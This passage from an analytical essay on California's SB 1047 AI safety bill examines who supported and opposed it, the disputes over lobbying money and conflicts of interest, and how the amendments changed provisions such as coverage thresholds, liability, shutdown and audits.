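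Olle also had an argument that joined the two. She told Lovely that the bill was about "Who decides?", and that the few people then setting safety standards for AI could "fit in a minivan". Someone worried about monopoly and someone worried about a pandemic could both object to that. The arrangement also fits poorly with Ball's claim that many effective altruists want a single laboratory or the government to control AI, since CalCompute was meant to let more people build it.

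Legislators often widen support for a bill by adding a benefit for a particular group. CalCompute won the bill a sponsor, but apparently not the support of university researchers, the group it was supposed to serve. They had far more to gain from it than the average resident did, yet academics from across the University of California signed an open letter against the bill, and Ball counted hundreds of academic researchers among its critics. One reason may be that the benefit was remote. The bill called for a plan for a cluster but provided no money to build it, while researchers who worked with open-weight models feared losing access to them much sooner.

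The alliance lasted, however. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action both sponsored Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, which again included CalCompute, according to the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### Researchers and AI company employees

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research laid much of the groundwork for modern AI, were the bill's most prominent scientific supporters. They signed a letter with Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor known for his work on the internet. They warned that AI could help people attack infrastructure or develop weapons "within years, rather than decades". The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom’s Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024) quotes the three scientists as calling the bill "remarkably light-touch"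 relative to the risks. There is little reason to doubt that concern about these risks was their motive.

Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, had a second reason for supporting the bill. He saw the fight as another instance of the power of money in American politics, a subject on which he had campaigned for years. If the bill failed, he thought, it would show that the country could no longer deal with even its most serious threats. He wrote that the bill was directly concerned with more practical harms, such as attacks on infrastructure, and he did not rest his case on human extinction. Wiener, Olle and Encode Justice's founder, Sneha Revanur, told Lovely much the same about their own priorities.

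Scientists of this standing could vouch for the bill in the way Trumbull thinks matters most. Their support would have helped more if the field had been united, but equally well-known researchers, including Yann LeCun of Meta and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, opposed the bill, so legislators who couldn't judge the science had to choose between experts.

Some current and former employees of AI companies also supported the bill. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and publicly criticised it, backed the bill and predicted that, contrary to critics' claims, it would not stifle progress. One anonymous researcher at a leading company told Lovely that colleagues working on safety there seemed "broadly supportive". On September 9, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, at least 113 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking him to sign the bill. They cited severe risks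 such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

These employees had more at stake personally than most supporters. The bill would have protected them if they reported dangers, which gave them a private reason to want it. But many presumably held shares in companies that opposed the bill, and those still employed were publicly contradicting their own managers. On balance, their financial interest probably lay in opposing the bill, which makes their stated concern about catastrophe easier to believe. They were still a small minority of the industry's workforce.

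A few companies also supported the bill. Wiener told the April hearing that Imbue, an AI start-up that expected to fall under the bill, had written in support without asking for changes. Anthropic eventually cautiously endorsed the amended bill.

### Elon Musk

Musk, whose company xAI was building large models, endorsed the bill in a post on X. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that he called the decision a "tough call" but thought governments should regulate AI like any other technology that puts the public at risk. He had been talking about the dangers of AI for years, and Hendrycks had advised xAI on safety since 2023 for a dollar a year. Astral Codex Ten speculates that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for the endorsement.

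Concern about catastrophic risk seems to explain Musk's support better than a wish to burden his rival OpenAI, the motive a follower of Stigler might suspect. The bill would have applied equally to any xAI model above the thresholds, and xAI was newer and had less revenue than OpenAI. Musk's main value to the campaign was probably that nobody could easily dismiss him as a Democrat who disliked technology companies. He could easily have funded the whole campaign, but his public contribution was a post.

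### Unions, actors and the National Organization for Women

Labour groups supported the bill early. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff listed "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" among the bill's supporters. The best-known union to join was SAG-AFTRA, which represents screen actors and had been lobbying, with some success, for protection against AI copies of its members' work.

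SB 1047 would have done nothing about such copies. Even Astral Codex Ten, which welcomed the union's support, said the union's letter to Newsom read as if the union would back almost any bill against AI, however far from its own complaint.

In late September more than a hundred people from Hollywood, including Shonda Rhimes and Mark Hamill, signed a separate letter for the bill. It dealt more directly with catastrophic risk, a subject that a few of the campaign's backers in show business had engaged with before. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt had long been involved in effective altruism, and Adam McKay had directed *Don't Look Up*, a film about people who ignore an approaching comet. Others seem to have had different reasons. Ball says, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, that Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members, some of whom dismissed the possibility of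 catastrophe but supported the bill because they disliked AI in general.

The National Organization for Women, a feminist membership group, also asked Newsom to sign. Both it and the actors' union had formed long before anyone worried about frontier models, and for unrelated reasons. They illustrate Olson's point that a group formed for one purpose can take up another with little extra effort. Their support is weak evidence of how many of their members feared an AI disaster.

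Even with these additions, the coalition looked small on paper. According to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*, a Senate analysis listed more than three opponents for every supporter. Such a list counts a union with many thousands of members and a new start-up as one each, so it measures how many parties registered a position but is weak evidence of how many people agreed with them.

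### The argument over effective altruist money

Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, argued that the safety side was itself a small, well-funded interest within the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them rank AI catastrophe among the world's most important problems.

Ball's account begins with the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, when legislators felt they had to do something about AI but didn't know what. He says that almost all the groups then working on AI policy were worried about catastrophe, and that effective altruists largely funded them. Legislators listened to these groups because they were "the only ones who showed up". The US Senate later heard from more than 150 people with a wide range of views and became less alarmed. But Wiener, Ball says, relied on one camp and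 ignored much larger groups of his own constituents, including start-up founders and investors.

Ball also pointed to an older connection. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that campaign for more housing, Wiener's best-known cause. California YIMBY had received $500,000 of this by the time it sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills, which became law in 2021.

The first part of this is convincing, and Calvin's account of policymakers asking the Center for advice fits it well. The comparison with Washington is less fair, because the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet argued against the bill at the same April hearing where Gandhi and Olle spoke for it. If policymakers in Sacramento heard only one side, that lasted a few months at most.

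The housing money is weak evidence that anyone influenced Wiener on AI. A foundation that wants more housing will naturally support the allies of a legislator who also wants it. The connection may have helped Wiener meet people who worried about AI, but Ball gives no evidence that a donor asked Wiener for the bill or that Wiener expected anything in return.

A wealthy foundation paid for much of the expertise behind the bill. Whether this made the safety side a special interest depends on who would have benefited. If a donor spends $1 million to help pass a safety law and the law works, the donor gets the same protection as everybody else, and its share of that protection is worth far less than the donation. A developer that spends $1 million to defeat the law is also a concentrated source of money paying for influence, but it stands to recover its spending because it avoids the cost of complying.

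By the same reasoning, donor funding alone can't discredit an argument. The Mercatus Center also relies on donations, and that doesn't weaken Ball's case against the bill. He too was speaking for a diffuse group, the people who would gain from faster progress and open models.

Ball's objection still has some merit, because donors who gain nothing financially can be wrong about what other people need. The people at risk could not dismiss Open Philanthropy or tell it to work on something else. Its priorities help explain why the group with the most technical expertise was ready to draft a law about mass casualties rather than one about lost jobs or deepfakes. Advocates can also gain influence, and Ball notes that people who help write a law are well placed to get jobs enforcing it.

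Musk and a venture-backed start-up supported the bill, and many academics with no company to protect opposed it. Lovely's opposite account, which set AI's capitalists against civil society, workers and the public, is therefore also too simple.

### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling tools for testing and securing AI models. It launched publicly on July 16, 2024, while the bill was still before the Assembly. The next day, Pirate Wires reported that he could profit from a market his own bill would create, since SB 1047 required developers to test their models and hire outside auditors. Gray Swan had already won a contract worth about £129,000 from the British government.

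Hendrycks replied that auditors under the bill would check whether a company had done what it promised, as an accounting firm might, and would not judge the quality of its tests. Gray Swan had no plans to offer such audits. Pirate Wires answered that a developer would still need tools to run its tests before an auditor could check them, and that Gray Swan sold such tools.

On July 25 Gray Swan (2024) said that it took no position on the bill, would never become an auditing company and had a business model that did not depend on the bill's provisions. It added that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, and would stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten values the stake at about $20 million, although any valuation of such a young company is uncertain.

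Pirate Wires had the stronger argument about testing tools. Gray Swan's statement dealt mainly with audits, but a law that forces companies to test their models is likely to help a company that sells tests. Hendrycks therefore spent several months promoting a bill that might have made him money. The possible profit is easy to overstate, because only a handful of developers would have had to comply at first, and some already had their own testing teams. Money also does not explain his conduct very well, since he had been warning about AI before Gray Swan launched and gave up his shares when he had to choose between them and the bill.

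His decision removed the financial conflict, but the wider dispute continued. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reported in October 2025 that David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had separately accused certain safety advocates of acting for themselves or for billionaires behind the scenes. Safety groups told Zeff that the accusations were meant to intimidate them.

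## Who organised the opposition

Trade associations opposed SB 1047 from the spring of 2024, and in June two venture investors turned that opposition into a public campaign. Most of the large developers also opposed the bill, but they relied mainly on letters and their trade associations. Well-known academics and open-source programmers, some of whom had no company to protect, also joined the opposition.

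### The large developers

The companies most likely to train covered models had the most direct reason to fight the bill. An Assembly Judiciary Committee analysis, cited in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, listed Google as opposed unless the bill was amended, Meta as having "concerns", and IBM as opposed outright. Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta said the bill would deter innovation.

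OpenAI waited until August 21, a week before the Assembly vote, to send Senator Scott Wiener a letter opposing the bill. The company argued that AI rules should come from the federal government and warned that companies would leave California if the bill passed (Fortune, 2024). Wiener's office (2024) replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* that the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". Wiener also told the Los Angeles Times, for *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), that he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his own, but he thought Congress was unlikely to pass one. If he was right about Congress, a company that wanted no rules would have sent the same letter as one that sincerely wanted federal rules.

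The large developers had already promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities. One reason they still objected to a law requiring such tests is that nobody can sue a company for breaking a voluntary promise like that. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told The Markup that liability was "alien to tech" and was what the companies feared. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* similarly argues that a licensing system might have protected established companies from newcomers, but that no company wants to be easier to sue. In their long letters to legislators, the developers said little about the bill's protections for whistleblowers, and Google declined to comment on those protections.

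Stigler's theory fits this case poorly. It predicted that some of the largest developers would welcome a burden on their smaller rivals, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator did portray the bill as a plot by the market leaders. But Transformer found no Big Tech company that publicly supported the bill. The two developers that eventually did, xAI and Anthropic, were much younger than Google or Meta.

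### Trade associations and the three-to-one tally

Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against the bill or belonged to an association that did, such as TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association or the Chamber of Progress. Transformer, which compiled this list, cautioned that members don't necessarily agree with everything their association says. Anthropic, for example, later supported the bill. An association is convenient for a company with doubts about a bill because it already has lobbyists in Sacramento and signs letters in its own name rather than the company's.

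The California Chamber of Commerce led the largest coalition. It objected at each stage, from a May 8 letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee (SIIA, 2024) to a request for a veto in September. The registered opponents that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed in June included some surprising organisations, among them the California Land Title Association, a group of fuel retailers and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members supply barriers and warning lights for roadworks.

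None of these organisations was ever likely to train a $100 million model. Like the actors' union and the National Organization for Women, which supported the bill, they already existed and could add their names with almost no effort.

The June list had 39 supporters and 19 opponents, plus two groups that opposed the bill unless it changed. By the end of August, Pluribus News reported, more than 150 organisations and individuals had come out against the bill, including San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, and several members of Congress. In the Senate analysis from that time, opponents outnumbered supporters by more than 3 to 1. If the lists are comparable, opponents had increased about sevenfold in ten weeks and supporters only slightly.

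The bill's text also changed during those weeks, but probably not enough to explain such a jump. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, thought venture capital firms had activated their network of AI companies. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, rejected the idea that a narrow group was behind the opposition. In a post quoted by Semafor, he wrote of "massive public outcry" among researchers, academics and businesses.

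The tally can't settle that disagreement. Registering a position takes little more than an email, so the opponents may have been better at finding people to sign. The count also doesn't show how strongly the signatories felt.

### Why investors without a covered model fought hardest

Andreessen Horowitz, one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, ran the loudest campaign against the bill, although neither developed frontier models. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. Y Combinator organised a letter that roughly 140 start-ups signed, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. In August the National Venture Capital Association joined the opposition, pointing out that more than 4,200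 Californian AI start-ups had raised money since 2020 (NVCA, 2024).

Part of the explanation is that an investor with small stakes in many start-ups could solve their collective action problem. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that it had over $35 billion in committed capital and that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI companies. Suppose that the bill would have cost each of 100 start-ups $50,000 a year (an invented figure, like those in the earlier example). None of them would have paid $500,000 for a campaign to defeat it. But an investor that owned a tenth of each would have lost $500,000 a year, so the campaign would have paid for itself within a year. A founder who hopes for more help from an investor also has a private reason to sign that investor's letter, although many of the signatories may have signed because they agreed with it.

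Hardly any start-ups would have trained a covered model, but the bill could still have cost them money, mainly because many build their products on open-weight models, which they can use and modify without paying the developer. Users had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than 300 million times. If the bill had made Meta stop publishing its largest models, these start-ups might have had to buy access to a closed model instead. Andreessen Horowitz also invested directly in open-source developers, so it could have lost money on them as well as on the start-ups that used open-weight models.

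The two investors also owned stakes in OpenAI, but this explains little about why they opposed the bill. A shareholder in OpenAI would have borne some of the cost of complying but would have gained if the bill had kept out competitors. Critics often bring up the stakes because the investors claimed to speak for small companies.

The bill's opponents may have worried more about later laws than about SB 1047 itself. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said in June that it would "set a precedent for other states" and have effects well beyond the United States. His firm complained that American regulators usually step in when a product reaches consumers, whereas SB 1047 would regulate its development. Once a state had accepted regulation at that stage, it could lower the thresholds. Wiener gave opponents some reason to expect other states to follow California when he cited its 2018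 privacy law to founders at Y Combinator as an example of a state setting a standard that others followed.

Fear of precedent would also explain why the investors showed little interest in amending the bill. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener wrote on July 1 that Y Combinator had been among the first organisations he approached in 2023, and that neither it nor Andreessen Horowitz had yet sent him a detailed proposal. Andreessen Horowitz's fourteen-page reply a month later offered no alternative wording. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to Assembly members after the August amendments, said that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill.

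All of these motives gave the same few firms reason to oppose the bill, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. They are also compatible with sincere belief. People who invest in start-ups for a living probably think start-ups are good for the world, and may have thought so before they invested in any.

### Academics and open-source developers

The three best-known scientific opponents were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist (Fortune, 2024). In June, LeCun asked whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry" (The Nation, 2024). His view suited his employer, but he and Ng had also long doubted that AI was likely to cause a catastrophe. To anyone with those doubts, a law to prevent one has drawbacks and almost no benefits.

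Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor, co-founded Databricks, an AI company built on open-source software. He told The Markup that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the top six already came from China, according to a ranking method he had helped devise. Separately, researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford signed a letter against the bill. CalChamber (2024) publicised the letter along with its own objections.

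Li argued in Fortune in early August that the bill would punish developers, hold back open-source work and damage academic research. Her article became controversial partly because Andreessen Horowitz had invested in World Labs, the start-up she had co-founded, which supporters of the bill saw as a conflict of interest.

Readers deserved to know about the investment, just as they deserved to know about Dan Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan. But the investment doesn't show that Li wrote what an investor wanted. She had worked at a university for most of her career, and many academics with no such backer made the same complaint about open models. Whether she was right depends on how the bill's text would have affected the release of those models.

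Some opponents changed their minds when the bill's text changed. Samuel Hammond, a fellow at a centrist think tank, had been against the bill but called the August version "very reasonable", according to Obsolete. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said that the amendments further addressed his two main concerns. This is good evidence that their objections were sincere. The Chamber of Commerce's continued opposition is weaker evidence of insincerity, because someone can sincerely believe that a state shouldn't regulate AI models at all.

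### Prison for developers

Legislators amended SB 1047 several times, so a criticism that was fair in May could be wrong by September. The best-known criticism was never accurate. It came from Y Combinator's June letter, which said that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

At the time, the bill required a senior officer to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms a covered model might cause and how likely the company's safety plan was to fail. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath. A wrong prediction, an honest mistake or a failure to foresee a disaster is not perjury.

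Andreessen Horowitz conceded that he was "generally correct" about this but argued more narrowly that the officer would have to swear to matters of judgement, such as the size of a harm that had never happened, and might fear prosecution for leaving something out. Lawyers would then tell companies to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates useless. The firm cited research on financial disclosure, which found that analysts made worse decisions once companies disclosed too much.

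Y Combinator's claim was false, and Andreessen Horowitz's worry was at least arguable. The Chamber of Progress mixed the two in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. It correctly noted that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California, then suggested that a developer could face the charge for failing to imagine what users might do. The August amendments removed the penalty of perjury, and the final bill required only a signed statement of compliance.

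### Burdens on start-ups

Wiener told the investors that start-ups weren't covered, because the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. That was nearly right, but the June text also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, that much computing would have cost $30 million, far more than an ordinary start-up could afford, but the cost would have fallen as computing became cheaper. Andreessen Horowitz was right to point out the gap, and the August amendments closed it with the $10 million minimum.

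Its letter contained two weaker arguments. One was that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. But the June text placed the duties on developers, which it defined as those who had trained a covered model or fine-tuned one past the threshold. A start-up that only adapted a model, without passing that threshold, would not have had those duties.

Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that at least three existing models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4. But the companies had trained these models from scratch, and the threshold applied only to models made by fine-tuning a covered model. No covered model was publicly known to exist.

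Wiener's assurance was also a little too broad. The bill would have placed direct duties on almost no start-ups, but several of Andreessen Horowitz's had raised well over $100 million to pay for training, and a few of those might have spent enough on a single model to be covered. Imbue, the start-up that wrote in support of the bill, expected to fall under it.

The Chamber of Commerce had a better complaint in the spring. Earlier versions of the bill exempted a developer from most duties if it could show that its model had no hazardous capability, but the developer had to make that judgement before training, when there was nothing to test. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22" and said it would stop companies from training frontier models. That prediction was exaggerated, because a company that didn't qualify for the exemption could still train its model and follow the other rules.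 But the privacy committee's staff agreed that the exemption was confusing, and the committee removed it in June. The Chamber of Progress left its version of the complaint on its campaign page, which quoted the old wording.

### A kill switch for open models

Opponents also claimed that requiring developers to be able to shut a model down could act as a "de facto ban" on open-source AI. Developers can't switch off a copy on a stranger's computer, so a law that required them to do so would have ended open releases.

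Before the June amendments, the definition of a full shutdown covered copies on machines belonging to the developer or to a computing cluster's operator. On a first reading, this included an open-weight copy running in somebody else's data centre. Another clause exempted models under standard, non-negotiated licences, which include most open-source licences. The Chamber of Commerce rightly called the exemption "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

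The new definition in June covered the training of a covered model, the covered model itself, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Wiener said this made it "crystal clear" that the shutdown duty ended when a model left the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, noting that "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives. It concluded that a developer would have to be able to shut down every covered model, wherever it was.

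Wiener had the better of this argument. That definition alone allows the reading, but the text also defined an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so a downloaded copy was a derivative outside the developer's control. He was less convincing when he said that the bill had never required anything else, given what it had said about clusters. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) was still warning Newsom about "kill switches" in September, when it asked for a veto.

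### Liability and the release of open models

The opponents' strongest argument was about who is responsible for what other people do with a model. Midha (2024, in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*) said that the bill held developers liable for "downstream use or modification". Meta argued that this liability would make companies stop publishing their models.

Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for altered copies of a model until somebody had fine-tuned them with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing that made a model subject to the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which supported the bill, acknowledged that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety across all the fine-tuning possible below that limit. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to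 100 examples. The committee's staff put this at about 200,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes, while leaked figures suggested that GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion. A developer can hardly test every alteration in advance if a few hundred pages of text are enough to change a model.

The bill at first required developers only to give "reasonable assurance" of safety, which it expressly distinguished from certainty, and after the August amendments it required them to take reasonable care. A court might well have decided that a company had been careful even if someone later misused its model, but Meta's lawyers might not have been willing to rely on that. It was therefore arguable that the bill would have discouraged open releases, and the amendments reduced that risk without removing it.

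Some related fears were easier to address. From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, gave the hypothetical example of a criminal who used a model to write an ordinary email, then added a link to malicious software. Early versions of the bill counted a model combined with other software as a derivative, so the model's developer might have been held responsible for the result. The final text excluded harms from such combinations if the model had not materially contributed to them.

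Wiener was himself wrong to write that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer had neglected its duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". The bill also allowed action against an imminent threat to public safety, before anyone had been hurt. He was more accurate in saying that victims could already sue a developer of any size under ordinary negligence law. Andreessen Horowitz replied, fairly, that contracts between developers and users often bar such claims for purely financial losses, and that the bill's penalties went well beyond existing law.

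By September the Chamber of Commerce was telling Newsom that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". Neither claim was true of the version on his desk, which required developers to take reasonable care. That is a test of fault, so a developer that had taken reasonable care would not have breached the duty.

### Companies leaving California

Y Combinator wrote that companies outside California would be free of the bill's burdens, which would give those in the state "a massive incentive" to leave. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, as the state's privacy law does.

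Andreessen Horowitz then pointed out that the text did not mention doing business in California. The June definition of a developer, at least, named no connection to the state. The firm argued that courts usually presume a state's laws stop at its borders, so a company could escape the bill by leaving. It also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it heavily burdened commerce between states. The first argument weakens the second, since a law that companies can avoid by leaving California doesn't burden the rest of the country very much. Lawyers often argue in the alternative like this, and a court might have accepted either point, but Y Combinator had stated as fact a claim that depended on an uncertain reading of the bill.

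The prediction that companies would leave is harder to judge. Wiener recalled that technology companies had said the same about the privacy law and had stayed. Andreessen Horowitz listed companies that had moved their headquarters or built large sites elsewhere, including Tesla, HP and Apple, and noted that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. None of this shows that a particular regulation drove anyone out. The firm's best example was that Apple and Meta had announced they would hold back some AI products from the European Union because of its rules. Californians might have faced similar delays even if no company had left.

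### Lobbying and campaign money

Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California between July and September 2024, the most any company or group had reported for a single quarter in a decade. According to CalMatters (2024), most of this went to two groups: the California Taxpayers Association received $2.75 million, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association received $7 million. Both used the money mainly to advertise against two bills that would have made technology platforms pay for news, rather than to oppose SB 1047.

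This leaves a little under $1 million for everything else Google did in Sacramento that quarter. The company lobbied on more than 30 bills, and it lobbied the governor's office and several agencies. Even if it had spent all of that money on SB 1047, the amount would have been less than a tenth of the headline figure. The Computer and Communications Industry Association also opposed SB 1047, so some of the $7 million may have indirectly helped the opposition.

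According to a second analysis by CalMatters (2024), Google used some of its lobbying money against Wiener's bill. Nobody outside the company can tell how much, because California requires employers of lobbyists to report only a total for each quarter. Amazon's total of more than $918,000 for the quarter and Meta's of nearly $366,000 can't be broken down by bill either. Both companies would also have had to pay under the news bills.

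Google had good reason to care more about the proposals to fund local news than about SB 1047. One would have raised an estimated $500 million a year from the large platforms. In August, Google settled the matter by agreeing to provide $55 million over five years for local newsrooms and $70 million for an AI programme. Steve Glazer, the senator behind the larger proposal, said the company's lobbying reflected "the cheaper alternative".

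Google also gave $107,500 to the campaigns of 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on September 13. The legislature had adjourned two weeks earlier, so the donations could have affected votes on SB 1047 only if legislators had expected them. One recipient, Buffy Wicks, had written one of the news bills and negotiated the deal with Google. She also chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which had released SB 1047 in August. Because she had all these roles, Google's donation to her can't be attributed to any one of them.

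Wiener told CalMatters that Google had been a leading voice against his bill, but that its effort in the Capitol was "not a tidal wave of activity" and it had been much more active "online and on social media".

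## How amendments changed the bill

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024, five times in each chamber, according to LegiScan's list of drafts. The best-known changes came in August, after Anthropic, a San Francisco developer that the bill would have regulated, offered to support a narrower version. Anthropic gave the amended bill its qualified approval, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investors who had campaigned against the bill remained opposed.

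### From February to July

As introduced by Scott Wiener on February 7, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to judge, before training a model, whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability. This meant an ability to help cause mass casualties or similar harm that would be much harder to cause without such a model. A developer that could rule this out filed a certificate and was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise it had to write a safety plan, follow all applicable official guidance and industry best practice, and refrain from training while an unreasonable risk remained.

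This version set no minimum training cost. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to do about as well on standard tests. Because researchers keep finding ways to match earlier performance with less computing, the second criterion would have covered cheaper models each year. The developer of a cheap model could still have claimed the exemption if the model did worse on every relevant test than a model that already qualified for it.

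The Senate kept this structure. In the March 20 text, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, a developer that wrongly exempted itself in good faith would still count as compliant if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the rules. Operators of computing clusters could also now give universities a discount. In April the exemption's name changed from "positive safety determination" to "limited duty exemption". The new name was more accurate because the developer's judgement decided which duties it had but could not establish that the model was safe.

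The Assembly changed the bill much more. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* describes the June amendments as focusing the bill on very large models, clarifying who was liable for altered copies, and addressing open-source developers' fears about the shutdown rule. The bill would now apply only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also removed the exemption, added outside audits from 2028, and let the proposed Frontier Model Division revise the computing thresholds from 2027. The committee said its amendments would "clarify and strengthen" the bill.

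The June amendments weakened the bill for some models and strengthened it for others. A company planning to spend $20 million on a model no longer had to worry about the bill, while one planning to spend $200 million lost its chance of an exemption. The main safety drawback was that a future model could match the most dangerous ones at a fraction of the price and not be covered.

By July 3, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) protected employees who reported dangers from models the bill didn't cover, and it voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. But it only required developers to "consider" official guidance, which the February version would have required them to follow.

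| Provision | Senate texts, February and March | Assembly text, July 3 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance; no minimum cost | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Same as July |
| Fine-tuning | Original developer stays responsible, however much others fine-tune | Whoever fine-tunes with at least 3 × 10^25 operations becomes the developer | Same, but only above $10 million |
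| Standard for the safety plan | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Frontier Model Division | Part of the Department of Technology | Under a new five-member board | Abolished; board grows to nine members |
| Perjury | Applies to exemption certificates | Applies to yearly compliance certificates | Removed |
| Penalties before harm | Available for any violation | Available for any violation | Only for an imminent threat |
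| Court orders before harm | Only for an imminent threat | Only for an imminent threat | Available for any violation |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Required | Required | Required |
| Price rules | Uniform, public prices | Uniform, public prices | Removed |
| Outside audits | As the developer thinks appropriate | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2026 |
| Shutdown | All copies on machines a person owns, controls or rents | Training, the covered model, and derivatives the developer controls | Training, and only those models and derivatives the developer controls |
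| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Publication of the safety plan | None; copy to the Division | None; copy to the Division | Redacted copy for the public |

### The August amendments

Wiener announced the largest set of changes on August 15, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee released the bill from its suspense file. Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

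The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which moved the emphasis from the result to the developer's conduct. Under the older wording, the safety plan had to give reasonable assurance that a developer who followed it would not produce an unreasonably dangerous model. Reasonable care was the ordinary test in negligence law, so a company that took every sensible precaution and still produced a dangerous model would have had a better defence. Calvin argued that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm.

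The amendments restricted penalties but made court orders available in more cases, so the enforcement changes were less one-sided than most accounts suggest. Under the July version, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for any violation, but a court could order a developer to stop or change something only after harm or when a threat was imminent. The final text reserved penalties for harm and imminent threats, and allowed court orders for any violation. It also stopped listing deletion or shutdown of a model among the possible orders, although a court could still grant any relief it thought appropriate.

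A court order that delays a product can easily cost a company more than a $10 million penalty, so in principle the state gained a powerful way to act early. But it might rarely have used that power because, as Calvin noted, California courts grant such orders only to prevent irreparable injury, which is a hard standard to meet.

There was also disagreement about whether the amendments had really abolished the Frontier Model Division. From the New World, the newsletter that opposed the bill, said the Division had been "eliminated in name only" because a Board of Frontier Models remained. The board was a separate body that had sat above the Division in the text since June. The critics still had a point, because the Government Operations Agency inherited the power to revise the computing thresholds, issue safety guidance and write rules for auditors. But the amendments removed other powers,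 including those to charge developers fees, review their yearly certificates and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. The Attorney General would have had to find the technical expertise elsewhere.

Some of the August changes made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish their safety plans and audit reports, which previously only the state would have seen. Audits would start two years sooner, the state's rules for them would be binding, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important could face penalties.

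The amendments also broadened the definition of critical harm in two ways. The July text's cyberattack provision covered attacks on critical infrastructure only if a model had given precise instructions for them, and the final text added attacks that a model carried out itself. The July text also excluded harm from any publicly accessible information, while the final text excluded it only if an ordinary person could reasonably find that information. Calvin gave the example of a model that pieced together obscure virology papers to help someone build a biological weapon, a harm that would count even if the papers were all public.

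### What Anthropic asked for

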